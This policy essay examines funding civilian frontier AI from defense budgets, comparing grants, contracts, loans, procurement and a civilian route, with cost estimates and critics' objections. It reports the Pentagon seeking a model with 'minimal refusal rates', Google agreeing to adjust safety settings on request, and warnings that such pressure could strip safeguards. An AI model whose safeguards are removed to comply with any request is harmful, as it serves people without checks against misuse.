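# Consequences of Funding Civilian Frontier AI Through Defense Budgets

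## What it means to pay for civilian AI from a defense budget

Advanced AI now costs more than most civilian research budgets can cover, while defense budgets are rising fast. NATO members have pledged to spend 5% of GDP on defense and security by 2035. Some governments and policy analysts now ask whether part of that money could pay for AI that students, scientists and companies would use.

Henningsmoen (2025), for example, argued in *Establishing a Dual-use, Military-Civilian AI Compute Capability for Canada* that the Canadian federal government should put some of its new defense spending into computing centers. In peacetime, the centers would give students, researchers and start-ups cheap access to computing. In a war or other emergency, the Canadian Armed Forces would take over the capacity, because commercial computing may be impossible to buy then.

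Defense budgets are an appealing source of money for civilian AI because they are much larger than civilian AI budgets. Canada's civilian strategy for AI computing sets aside C$2 billion over five years, or C$400 million a year. Henningsmoen cites a forecast by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that Canada would have to spend C$235 billion a year by 2035 to meet the NATO pledge. That includes C$70.8 billion for the pledge's broader tier, which is 1.5% of GDP for infrastructure, resilience and innovation. One percent of that tier would be about C$700 million a year, well above the civilian strategy's annual budget.

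Henningsmoen's proposal leaves much open, including who would declare the emergency, what would then happen to a half-finished civilian project, and whose budget would pay. The budget question matters more than it may seem.

### Funded, counted or bought

If Canada's Parliament gives the defense ministry the money for the centers and the ministry pays the builders, the centers are defense-funded. The ministry can then write conditions into the agreement, such as priority access to the machines or a say in who may use them.

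If the innovation ministry instead pays from its own budget and Ottawa reports the expense to NATO as security spending, the centers are only defense-counted. The reporting gives the armed forces no control over them, and if the innovation ministry had planned to build the centers anyway, Ottawa has only relabeled them. Henningsmoen writes of investing "new defence spending" but points to the broader tier, where NATO's rules allow civilian ministries to pay, so the text fits either arrangement.

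Procurement differs from both because the armed forces buy access to a finished model, as a bank or hospital might. The price helps the developer recover its costs, but the developer has already decided what to build and found the money to build it. News stories about "Pentagon AI deals" routinely mix procurement with funding, and readers who do the same will badly overestimate how much of the industry the US military has paid for.

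### Why frontier AI costs so much

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the computing needed to train and run them. To train such a model, a developer processes huge amounts of data on many thousands of specialized chips, often for months, and pays for failed experiments as well as successful ones. Serving the finished model to customers requires more chips.

Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, gave an unusually clear view of what frontier AI costs when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's computing costs at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of the year and its contracts for future computing at $630 billion, 70% of which it cannot cancel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as showing commitments of roughly $800 billion.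 The quarterly figure includes the cost of serving customers, so it is not the cost of training alone. Even so, Anthropic spent nearly four times as much on computing in three months as Canada's civilian strategy provides for five years.

Private investors have so far been willing to cover the cost of developing frontier AI. According to Tully, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026 and held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. A civilian ministry that wants its own frontier developer is competing with private funding on that scale.

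The case for funding civilian frontier AI from a defense budget rests on the claim that the technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a Chatham House paper, treats dual use as a spectrum. Commercial cloud services that armies also use to run their systems are near the civilian end. Language models, which militaries adapt for intelligence analysis and targeting, are somewhere in the middle. Targeting software for drones is at the military end, though even this might have a civilian use in monitoring remote oil and gas installations. Almost any general-purpose model qualifies under a definition this broad, so calling a model dual-use does little to settle who should pay for it.

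### How the money reaches a developer, and what it buys

A research grant usually gives the payer the least control. The ministry picks the topic and the recipients, and it can decline to renew the grant. The researchers decide how to do the work and publish it unless they have agreed not to.

Under a development contract, the payer specifies what it wants made. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War) signed four such contracts with frontier developers in July 2025. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI agents for military and administrative work. The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* explains that these were prototype agreements outside the standard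 procurement rules.

The four agreements went well beyond software licenses. More than 400 pages of the paperwork became public in September 2026, after a lawsuit by the news site The Intercept. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that the companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and that all four agreements provided for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other. According to contract wording reproduced by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the companies also had to give the Pentagon forecasts of the risks their upcoming models might bring.

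Whether such a contract governs the model's behavior is in dispute. In one released document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom refuse a military request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the document a draft and said it had rejected the clause. A government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for the clause, which is useful evidence of what a payer will try to get when it commissions a system.

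Loans and equity give the funder financial influence over the company. A lender can demand collateral and set conditions for each payment, but it does not normally tell the borrower what to research. If the loan comes with shares, or with warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), the lender may become a part-owner with a say in how the company is run.

The Pentagon funds civilian AI through its Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to industries it considers important for national security. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the office was discussing a loan of about $5 billion to Fluidstack, which supplies AI computing and works with Google and Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *美国国防部拟向AI云计算公司Fluidstack提供50亿美元贷款，强化本土数据中心供应链* (2026), a Chinese account of the story, the money would strengthen the US supply chain for data centers and the manufacture of their parts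 rather than go directly into a new data center. The office could lend more than $200 billion over the next few years, according to the same account.

One company can draw on several funding channels at once. The Pentagon announced a conditional $150 million loan to PsiQuantum, which is building a commercial quantum computer (*Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Signs $150 Million Conditional Loan Commitment*, 2026). The company had recently won funding from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious early research.

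Henningsmoen has shared computing in mind. The ministry that pays for the machines gets priority, meaning it decides who uses them and can remove all other users in a crisis. It need not have any say over what civilians do with their computing time, or any claim on the results. Its degree of control depends on how often it declares a crisis, so the missing rule in the Canadian proposal is a serious gap.

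Procurement gives a defense department a buyer's control over AI. The department can negotiate contract terms, and beyond the contract, its main leverage is the option to buy from another company. The same buyer can get quite different terms from different sellers. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that when Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its model for "all lawful use", it also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI said that it kept "full discretion" over its own.

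In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the two fell out over the limits the company placed on military use of its models. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven other companies to use their AI on its classified networks. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said that relying on a single company would have been irresponsible (*US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, San Mateo Daily Journal).

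Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, responded that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. He had an incentive to minimize the effect, but Tully's figures are consistent with his claim. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, the quarter after the designation. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, but the company clearly did not depend on the Pentagon for its survival.

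### A civilian route

Germany is trying to start frontier AI developers without going through its defense ministry. SPRIND, its federal agency for breakthrough innovation, is running a €125 million competition that aims to create at least three European frontier labs. In July 2026, it named ten teams from five countries (SPRIND, 2026). Each can receive up to €3 million in a first stage that lasts until February 2027. A jury will then choose up to six teams to receive another €8 million each, and up to three of those will receive a final €15.5 million each.

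SPRIND takes no shares in return. It exercises control through the entry rules and the two cuts. To qualify, a team had to propose an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement on some essential measure, such as the data or energy a model needs. SPRIND ruled out incremental improvements to existing designs. These tests are technical, and a team can pass them without having any military user in mind.

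The difficulty with SPRIND's competition is its small size. The whole competition costs less than the ceiling on any one of the Pentagon's four contracts from 2025. To address this, SPRIND plans to help each of the three winners raise €1 billion from public and private investors in autumn 2028. So the civilian route also depends on finding larger funders, and a defense ministry could in principle be one of the public investors.

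### Is the Pentagon a customer or a financier?

The large figures that circulate for US military AI spending need careful reading. Dawson, Denford and Desouza, in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, counted $7.2 billion in federal obligations, meaning money that agencies had committed to pay. The contracts' potential value, if agencies used every option, was $91.8 billion, of which the Department of Defense accounted for $90.7 billion, or 98.9%.

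Both totals come from Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) and cover contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, so neither is a single year's spending. Most of the money goes to firms other than frontier developers. The firms with the largest totals are Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, which mostly build and run systems for government. They pass some of what they earn to frontier developers as payment for access. For example, Grimm notes in *Getting frontier access* that Palantir's targeting system, Project Maven, contains frontier models. Totals by vendor don't show how large that share is.

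The best public figure for direct payments to frontier developers is still the total of the four contract ceilings from 2025, which is $800 million over two years. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may pay, and actual payments can be much lower. Even the full amount is tiny next to the defense budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion for a single year. The amounts are also small for the developers, since each $200 million ceiling would have covered a little over three days of Anthropic's computing costs in the second quarter of 2026.

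The Pentagon uses civilian AI products on a large scale. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) describes the May agreements as procurement contracts and reports that more than 1.3 million Defense Department staff have adopted GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal in August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

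The Pentagon is mainly a customer of the frontier developers. It has paid them for some development work but has not financed the models themselves to any significant degree.

Lending could change this. A $5 billion loan to Fluidstack would be more than six times the four ceilings combined, and the Pentagon is considering larger loans in other industries. Faturechi and Davis (2026), in *Startup tied to Donald Trump Jr. could get historic $15B Pentagon loan*, reported in November on a possible $15 billion loan to Hadrian Automation to build factories for defense production. Bego expects that if investors lose patience with the cost of AI, governments will come under pressure to keep the spending going for strategic reasons. A government that had been a customer might then quickly become a financier. But the Fluidstack loan was still under discussion when it was reported, and it would pay for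 parts and factories rather than for training models.

People usually cite semiconductors, GPS and the internet as precedents. All three grew out of Cold War military contracts, and the armed forces paid for the technology while engineers were still inventing it. These cases are a fair guide to a scheme like Henningsmoen's, in which a defense ministry would pay for the computing itself, but a much weaker guide to American companies that can lose the Pentagon's business and still double their revenue in the next quarter. For those companies, we have more direct evidence in what a very large customer has managed to get from them.

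The disagreement over defense money is about how it affects four things. The first is openness, or whether researchers can still publish their results and share their models. The second is safety research, along with the limits developers set on how customers may use their systems. The third is oversight, which may change because the committees and auditors that watch a defense ministry are seldom the ones that watch a research ministry. The fourth is export status, since military money can bring a technology under stricter rules about which foreigners may have it.

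## The case for using defense money

Supporters argue that frontier AI has become a security asset, and that a country without its own is vulnerable to countries that do have it. Outside the US and China, they say, civilian budgets and private investment are too small to pay for it, while defense budgets are rising fast and politicians are reluctant to cut them. They add that military funding has led to civilian technology before, usually citing computer chips. They conclude that part of the new defense money should go to AI.

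Hardly anyone defends the whole argument. Some of its best-known supporters want defense money for AI, but mostly for weapons. Others want a frontier AI project but do not say that a defense ministry should pay for it. Henningsmoen's Canadian proposal comes closest to the whole argument, but it covers only computing centers.

Most of the premises are factual claims that anyone can check: how much civilian and private money there is, how fast defense budgets are growing, and what earlier military funding produced. The claim that frontier AI is a security asset is harder to test because it is partly a forecast. The conclusion is a judgment about priorities, and it assumes, though supporters seldom say so, that civilians could still freely use AI that a defense ministry had paid for.

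### Why AI might be a security asset

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, is the most senior politician in Europe making the case for using defense money. She said in a speech that AI, semiconductors and quantum computing "are not mere tools; they are strategic assets", according to Forum Europa's *The EU Advocates for Technological Sovereignty and Self-Defence Against External Dependence*.

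The European Commission's *EU Defence Industry Transformation Roadmap* (2025) draws its evidence mainly from Ukraine. It cites an estimate that AI navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. This is good evidence that AI matters in war, but it gives little reason to build a frontier model. Software that steers a cheap drone is small and specialized, and a country can develop it without training a general-purpose model on thousands of chips.

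A better argument for frontier models, made by Leicht (2026) in *The Moonshot*, is that if the best systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, a country must either own one or depend on those who do. Leicht wrote the essay just after a US export order in June 2026 cut allies off from a leading American model.

Leicht accepts that each premise could fail. Models a few months behind the best might be good enough, the US might prove a more reliable supplier than it seemed in June, or researchers elsewhere might catch up by a different technical route. But the argument concerns the kind of AI that civilians use, because if the US cut off access, a hospital that runs on an American model would lose it on the same day as the army.

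### Too little money elsewhere

Leicht says that no venture capital market outside the US and China could fund a frontier project, even if several countries pooled their markets. European Commission figures support this. Private investors put a record €5 billion, or slightly more, into European defense and security start-ups in 2024, five times as much as in 2019. This was 10% of all European venture capital, which implies a total of about €50 billion. Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in its May 2026 round.

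The shortage is worst for companies that have outgrown their first investors. Bego reports that EU venture investment in dual-use AI grew by about 80% between 2024 and 2025, and that the EU had more deals than other markets, but that large, late-stage deals "remain elusive". Promising firms therefore move to the US or the Gulf to find capital. The Commission's main remedy, planned with the European Investment Bank, is a fund of up to €1 billion for growing defense companies. That might be enough to rescue some drone makers, but it is less than Anthropic spends on computing in three weeks.

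Public money is different because governments decide how much of it there is. Leicht points out that Germany has used special debt packages to borrow sums comparable to the cost of a frontier project. When a government says its civilian budget cannot pay for AI, it usually means that it has not chosen to enlarge that budget. Supporters are in effect claiming that voters and finance ministers will accept spending on defense that they would refuse for research.

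### Budgets that are growing

NATO reports that its European members and Canada increased defense spending by nearly 20% in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Their spending reached 2.3% of GDP, up from 1.4% in 2014. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, EU defense commissioner Andrius Kubilius told the European Parliament that EU countries would spend €6.8 trillion over ten years if they raised military spending to 3.5% of GDP by 2035.

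Kubilius added that EU countries invest about a hundred times more in defense than the EU's own institutions do. Virkkunen can therefore make proposals about this money, but national governments decide how to spend it.

An escape clause in EU budget rules also lets governments exceed the usual borrowing limits if the extra money goes to defense. *When Stars Align* (Teer and Spatafora, 2025), a brief for the EU Institute for Security Studies, recommends that the EU adopt NATO's definition of defense spending so that more dual-use investment qualifies. A finance ministry would then have a reason to prefer a dual-use AI project to an otherwise identical civilian one, because it could borrow more freely to fund the dual-use project.

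Virkkunen wanted about 10% of Europe's increased military investment to go to "disruptive" technologies developed in the EU, such as AI and quantum computing, according to the Financial Times' *Europe's defence spending spree must fund domestic AI, official says*. "We want to now encourage the member states to invest a bigger part," she told the newspaper in November 2025.

The official target is narrower than the headline version. The European Commission says it will encourage member states to spend at least 10% of their *armament procurement* budgets on emerging and disruptive technologies. Besides AI, that money would cover quantum computing, cyber defense, space systems and others. A government could meet the target by buying AI-guided drones, without buying anything civilians would use.

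When Virkkunen set out her plans for the job, she wanted to fund disruptive technologies for both civilian and military purposes, Payne reported. But the roadmap mostly describes armies taking up technology that civilian researchers have developed. It also proposes giving defense start-ups access to the EU's existing AI Factories, which are shared computing centers for AI. Henningsmoen's plan would do the reverse, using defense money to buy computing for civilians.

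AGILE, the first program to follow from the roadmap, is small. The Commission's proposal would put €115 million into defense technologies including AI, quantum technologies and drones (Euronews, 2026). Germany alone is spending slightly more than that on SPRIND's competition for civilian frontier labs. Under the roadmap, AGILE was to produce results within 6 to 12 months, which suits drones or battlefield software much better than a frontier model. Presenting the proposal, Virkkunen spoke of bringing disruptive technologies "to our warfare" (Virkkunen and Kubilius, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Kubilius*).

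Military planners also have other priorities for the money. Vice Admiral Carsten Stawitzki, one of Germany's top procurement officials, told a Berlin conference that Ukraine was "not a blueprint" for European rearmament. The Financial Times reports that Stawitzki supported new technology but said Germany's short-term priorities included fighter jets, long-range missiles and a shared nuclear deterrent. Teer and Spatafora concede that technology will have to compete with urgent needs such as ammunition and personnel. Politicians may protect the defense budget as a whole, but that would not guarantee AI a share of it.

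### The precedents

Teer and Spatafora make the fullest historical case. They argue that the US, China and Ukraine each faced a stronger or larger opponent, spent public money on dual-use technology to offset the disadvantage, and gained new commercial industries as a result. This money supported young companies through the "valley of death", the stage when a product looks promising but private investors still consider it too risky.

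Supporters of defense funding point mainly to the American chip industry. Fairchild Semiconductor's revenue rose fortyfold after it began making chips for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and Texas Instruments' sales surged similarly when the US Air Force chose the company's chips for Minuteman nuclear missiles. The industry that grew from these orders later supplied chips for personal computers, phones and pacemakers.

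Only the Minuteman order was military. Apollo was run by NASA, a civilian agency, so Fairchild's growth supports the case for a large civilian program at least as well as the case for a defense one. Both companies also benefited from large orders for chips. Those orders are more like the Pentagon's current purchases from frontier developers than like paying for a model's development.

The other two cases are weaker precedents for using a defense budget. China's gains in batteries and semiconductors came from Made in China 2025, an industrial policy that combined subsidies with rules favoring domestic suppliers. In Ukraine, some 500 companies now supply 96% of the armed forces' drones, but the civilian benefits are still predictions. Teer and Spatafora expect Ukrainian firms to sell drones to firefighters and police and to adapt wartime AI systems for border control and environmental monitoring.

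Bego explains how defense spending might help civilian AI. A defense ministry can be a young company's first large customer and help it grow when private capital is scarce. Defense companies that settle in the same city attract engineers, who later change jobs and take their ideas with them. Investors who come for the defense work may then fund other companies nearby. These effects can occur even if the ministry does not want a civilian product.

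Bego's examples are South Korea and Israel. South Korea's government drew its big corporations and technology firms into military production, and the country became an important arms exporter. This shows that civilian industry can serve defense, but it is weaker evidence that defense spending helps civilian industry. Israel is a better example. One index ranks its AI industry seventh in the world, although its economy ranks 29th. But many Israeli technology workers served in the armed forces, so part of the benefit may come from conscription and training, which a country cannot get by moving a research grant to its defense ministry.

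Bego's paper is also a forecast, with scenarios that Bego calls "inevitably speculative". Bego distinguishes the race to build the most advanced models from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, and expects smaller countries to do better in the last two. This argument supports spending defense money on companies that apply AI, but gives little reason to spend it on a frontier model.

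### The American version

US supporters of defense funding argue that the country must develop frontier AI before others do. They cannot argue that money is lacking, because private investors have been willing to pay for it.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The commission, which advises Congress, defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities across all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The proposal was the first of the report's ten key recommendations, and all 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted to approve the report.

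The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges companies to fill the government's orders before anyone else's. The commission named no sum and did not say which department should pay, so assigning the rating was the Pentagon's only definite role.

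Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) in February that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also been contracts with industry. Asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks "along the way" but preferred that the American government have the technology rather than the Chinese government. That is a reason the US might want to be first, but it doesn't explain how being first would keep the system under control.

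In November 2025, the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, which it presented as a scientific effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, according to LawAI. The mission's purpose is to use AI for science rather than to build AGI, and the Department of Energy runs its shared computing platform. IFP, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the mission had 26 goals, while the Manhattan Project had one.

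By July 2026 the Genesis Mission had more than $5 billion in federal commitments across more than 15 agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists work on chronic disease, childhood cancer, the power grid and space data. The Pentagon is one of many participants, and it takes part in several projects, including drug discovery, quantum computing and the design of weapons components. The total is modest for frontier AI, roughly equal to what Anthropic spent on computing in a single quarter.

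The administration compared its AI-for-science program to a wartime weapons project but gave most of the work to civilian agencies. A government can therefore make such comparisons, which supporters of defense funding might hope will help raise money, without giving the work to its defense ministry.

### What a frontier project would cost

Leicht's essay puts the cost for a group of middle powers to build a frontier developer from scratch at about $500 billion over four years. This is one of the few itemized estimates of that cost. The likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea free to join later.

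| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | $275–300 billion |
| Spending to keep political support, such as energy subsidies and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing to use until the new data centers open | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
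| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

The chips item pays for about 3 million advanced processors, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Leicht claims no expertise in chips or data centers and is confident only in the order of magnitude. The estimate may already be low. Leicht assumes that the project needs about as much computing as one large American developer had scheduled, and four months later Anthropic's filing showed $630 billion in contracts for future computing. But Anthropic needs much of that to serve its customers, and Leicht's project would have few in its early years.

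Spread evenly, $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year. Comparing this with the broader tier of NATO's pledge requires the combined GDP of Canada and the EU countries in NATO. Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* gives International Monetary Fund figures of $31.6 trillion for Europe's GDP and $2.4 trillion for Canada's. Subtracting Britain ($4.2 trillion), Russia ($2.5 trillion) and roughly $3.5 trillion for smaller economies outside the EU, NATO or both, such as Norway, Ireland and Switzerland, leaves nearly $24 trillion.

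The broader tier, at 1.5% of GDP, would be about $355 billion a year. Leicht's project would take 35% of it. NATO's figures imply a similar amount, about $370 billion in 2021 prices, for all its European members and Canada.

Supporters can fairly say that the money exists. NATO puts the 2025 rise in spending by its European members and Canada at close to $139 billion before adjusting for inflation, which is more than the project would cost in a year. But the broader tier also has to pay for civil preparedness, critical infrastructure and defense industries, and a single AI developer would consume over a third of it. The cost would be easier to bear if most of the tier were new money rather than spending that governments already do.

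Politicians and analysts have proposed much smaller sums. Henningsmoen's computing centers would need about 1% of Canada's broader tier. Even if Virkkunen's 10% applied to the whole €381 billion that EU countries spent on defense in 2025, by Bego's figures, it would come to €38 billion a year, less than half the yearly cost of Leicht's project. That money would also have to cover every other disruptive technology.

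Leicht would not accept a smaller project as a compromise. A developer a few months behind does not solve the problem if the US restricts its best models, and countries are better off buying those models if the US keeps selling them. Anyone who wants defense money for a modest national model therefore needs a different argument, such as Bego's about the growth of local industry.

Leicht also does not propose to use defense budgets. He expects national treasuries to bear most of the cost for the first four years, with help from pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and eventually private companies. In return, governments would own the developer, much as European states took stakes in Airbus. Leicht does suggest that governments regard later subsidies as an investment in "a vital defence contractor", but only to explain why a state might keep a loss-making company alive, and he does not specify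 which ministry would pay. He doubts that any coalition will try, because some very cautious governments would have to stake their finances on a speculative technology.

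## The case against, and the case that the terms matter more than the payer

Critics of using defense money for AI dispute that civilians could still freely use and study what a defense ministry had paid for, though most accept that the technology matters to security. Most of their arguments concern control, so they apply to defense-funded work but much less to a civilian project that a government merely counts toward its NATO pledge.

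Much of the organized opposition comes from European universities, which were reacting to the reverse arrangement, a plan to spend civilian research money on defense. Horizon Europe, the EU's €95.5 billion research program, funds only civilian work. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed letting the program's start-up arm, the European Innovation Council, support dual-use and defense companies. The League of European Research Universities (LERU) called this "unacceptable" and complained that the research budget was raided whenever a new political priority came up, according to Times Higher Education's *Alarm over EU plan to use Horizon funding for defence* (2025).

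The universities have so far lost most of this argument. That September, EU research ministers accepted dual-use projects on certain conditions, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme*. In June 2026, national governments agreed on a negotiating position for the next Horizon program (2028 to 2034). The European University Association (EUA, 2026) objects that the position makes "dual-use by design" a principle for the whole program. The position also allows the European Innovation Council to fund defense-only projects, with a cap on spending.

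These complaints are about protecting civilian budgets, so they don't fully apply to new defense money. In *Clarifying and optimising civil, dual-use and defence research and innovation* (2026), CESAER, an association of science and technology universities, strongly welcomes a larger European Defence Fund, provided the money does not come out of Horizon. The universities don't oppose defense-funded research in general, but their reasons for keeping civilian and defense programs separate are among the most detailed accounts of what could go wrong.

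### Drift toward military goals

Rees (2026), in *Defence Research in European Universities*, a paper for LERU, describes how a civilian project can become military without anyone deciding that it should. A university accepts funding for research on cybersecurity or pandemic preparedness. Each renewal emphasizes defense uses more and adds restrictions, while the research questions stay much the same. Each step looks minor, but after several the university has a different character.

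The way funders choose projects adds to the drift. Horizon relies on peer reviewers to judge scientific excellence, whereas the European Defence Fund considers military relevance, technical maturity and national priorities. Researchers who need the money will propose different work even if nobody orders them to. LERU has asked the EU to protect researchers from pressure to emphasize military applications to stay competitive, according to ERA Portal Austria's *LERU requests safeguards for dual-use research in FP10* (2026).

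Britain's Ministry of Defence openly wants such a shift. It says its new alliance with universities will "reorientate academia towards Defence and National Security", a phrase that appears in RUSI's *Can the Defence Universities Alliance Deliver Without Compromise?*. The alliance's charter, the UK government's *Defence Universities Alliance* (2026), aims for greater support for defense goals from UKRI, a civilian body that is the country's main public research funder. This supports the opponents' view of what defense ministries want, but it also shows that keeping research in a civilian budget does not keep military priorities out.

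Drift would probably look different in frontier AI. A ministry could more easily influence who gets computing time and which features the engineers build next than turn the model itself into a purely military product, because most of the money pays for chips and for training that serves every later use.

### Secrecy that spreads

Funders, rather than universities, usually decide whether research is secret. Rees warns that they can also classify work after it has begun, so a team may discover halfway through that it cannot publish. One of Rees's examples is machine learning for medical scans, which might come under controls because similar methods can interpret reconnaissance images.

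According to CESAER, restrictions could reach a whole field because almost all advanced technology has some possible military use. If officials put all of it into one "dual-use" category, civilian projects will face rules that only military ones need. CESAER warns that this could slow the research and lower its quality without improving its integrity.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that secrecy leads to bad decisions because fewer people can check the facts. Belfield partly blames secrecy for the American panics over a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" in the Cold War. Secrecy also changes daily work. At many secure government sites, staff work in windowless rooms without their own phones, answer questions about their finances and drug habits, and need permission to attend conferences abroad. Belfield thinks similar rules at AI companies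 would hurt recruitment and slow research.

The leading AI companies already keep much of their work secret for commercial reasons, so they have less openness to lose than universities and shared computing centers do. Belfield's security rules are also meant to stop foreign spies from stealing powerful models, and a company with such a model would need protection whether its money came from a ministry or from investors.

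### Competition for people and money

*The new NATO spending target will hamper Europe's innovation policy* (Frenken, 2025) estimates how much research could end up under defense policy. It assumes that about 20% of defense spending, including spending in NATO's broader tier, goes to research and development. On that basis, the pledge would raise the EU's research spending from 2.3% of GDP in 2024 to 2.9% in 2035, or by roughly €100 billion a year. The true figure is likely to be lower, because 20% is high for a tier that also covers ordinary infrastructure.

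Frenken worries that governments will cut civilian research to help pay for military research, and that defense companies will hire away civilian scientists and engineers. The EU's plans do not show such cuts so far. The Commission has suggested €175 billion for the next Horizon program, and in November 2026 a European Parliament committee asked for €200 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). Even the lower figure is far above the current program's budget, though inflation explains some of the increase and part of the money could go to dual-use work. National governments, which provide most public research money in Europe, might still make the cuts Frenken fears.

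Frenken and Bego describe much the same movement of people but draw opposite conclusions about how defense hiring affects civilian employers. Bego expects engineers who come to a city for defense work to carry ideas to civilian companies later. Both could be right if civilian employers lose staff at first and regain some after a few years. In frontier AI, a defense ministry would compete for staff mainly with private developers.

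### How other countries might respond

China is Bego's main example of what happens when foreigners stop believing that an AI industry is civilian. Under its doctrine of "civil–military fusion," Beijing expects private companies to help modernize the armed forces. American officials therefore see almost any Chinese technology as potentially military, and cite the doctrine to justify export controls on advanced chips. Bego thinks other governments could attract the same suspicion as they draw closer to their own AI companies, and that countries would then build rival systems to avoid depending on one another.

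In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) supports more European investment in AI but similarly warns that the technology's dual-use nature could worsen international tensions or lead to an arms race in autonomous weapons.

Customers may also become suspicious. Bego recounts reports that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to email and other cloud services after the US imposed sanctions on the court. This is a good reason to worry about foreign suppliers but weak evidence about funding, because the US government could impose sanctions whether or not it had paid for the service.

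Rival governments already have grounds for suspicion because they can see the Pentagon buying commercial AI, but the accounting can add to it. A government that reports a civilian AI project as defense spending has declared in an official document that the project serves its defense. A foreign official looking for a reason to restrict that project's exports or imports could quote the document. This is one of the few objections that apply to defense-counted AI as much as to defense-funded AI.

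### Whether armies and civilians should share models

Khlaaf and West (2024), researchers at the AI Now Institute, argue in *Mind the Gap* that commercial models are a poor basis for military systems. The models may contain personal information that adversaries could use for surveillance and targeting, and putting them into military systems gives attackers new ways in. Khlaaf and West conclude that armed forces may need to keep their AI separate from commercial models. If they are right, joint funding is less attractive.

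*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the related complaint that defense pilot programs for commercial models skipped the safety procedures that would have exposed these risks. It cites the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said the models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

The Pentagon has since done the opposite and uses commercial models widely, even for targeting. This shows that it finds the models useful, but Khlaaf and West may still be right about the risks. Their argument is about how armies use AI, but it also bears directly on funding. If soldiers need separate models, a defense ministry that pays for a civilian one will have to pay again for its own. Sharing chips and data centers, as Henningsmoen proposes, would still save money, because two models can run in the same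 building at different times.

### Getting the work back

Defense research requires secure buildings, staff with security clearances and people to manage the rules. Rees points out that these create a vested interest in continuing the research, and that a university that wants to stop must write off the buildings and find the people other work. Rees wonders whether such a university still has a free choice.

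Bego sees a similar trap for companies and governments. A government that regards an AI company as vital to national security will find it hard to regulate the company strictly or let it fail, and the company will find it hard to refuse the government's requests. Bego warns that both could feel pressure to remove safeguards and rush out harmful products.

Rees concedes that other kinds of funding create dependence too. Moving work out of a defense budget is harder only if the civilian ministry has meanwhile lost the money and staff to take it over. A government could guard against this without refusing the defense money, by keeping a civilian team in charge and setting an end date for the funding.

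### The conditional view

Most of these critics end up asking for conditions. Frenken suggests requirements on local content, sustainable energy, digital regulation and human rights. None of these would protect a researcher's right to publish, but they show that Frenken wants to steer defense money, not just stop it.

Rees goes further and doubts that the source of the money is a sound dividing line. If researchers publish their results, any army can use them, whoever paid. Civilian funders increasingly pick projects for security reasons too. Rees asks whether a university that accepts civilian money for AI safety research, but refuses a defense agency's money for identical work, is making more than a gesture.

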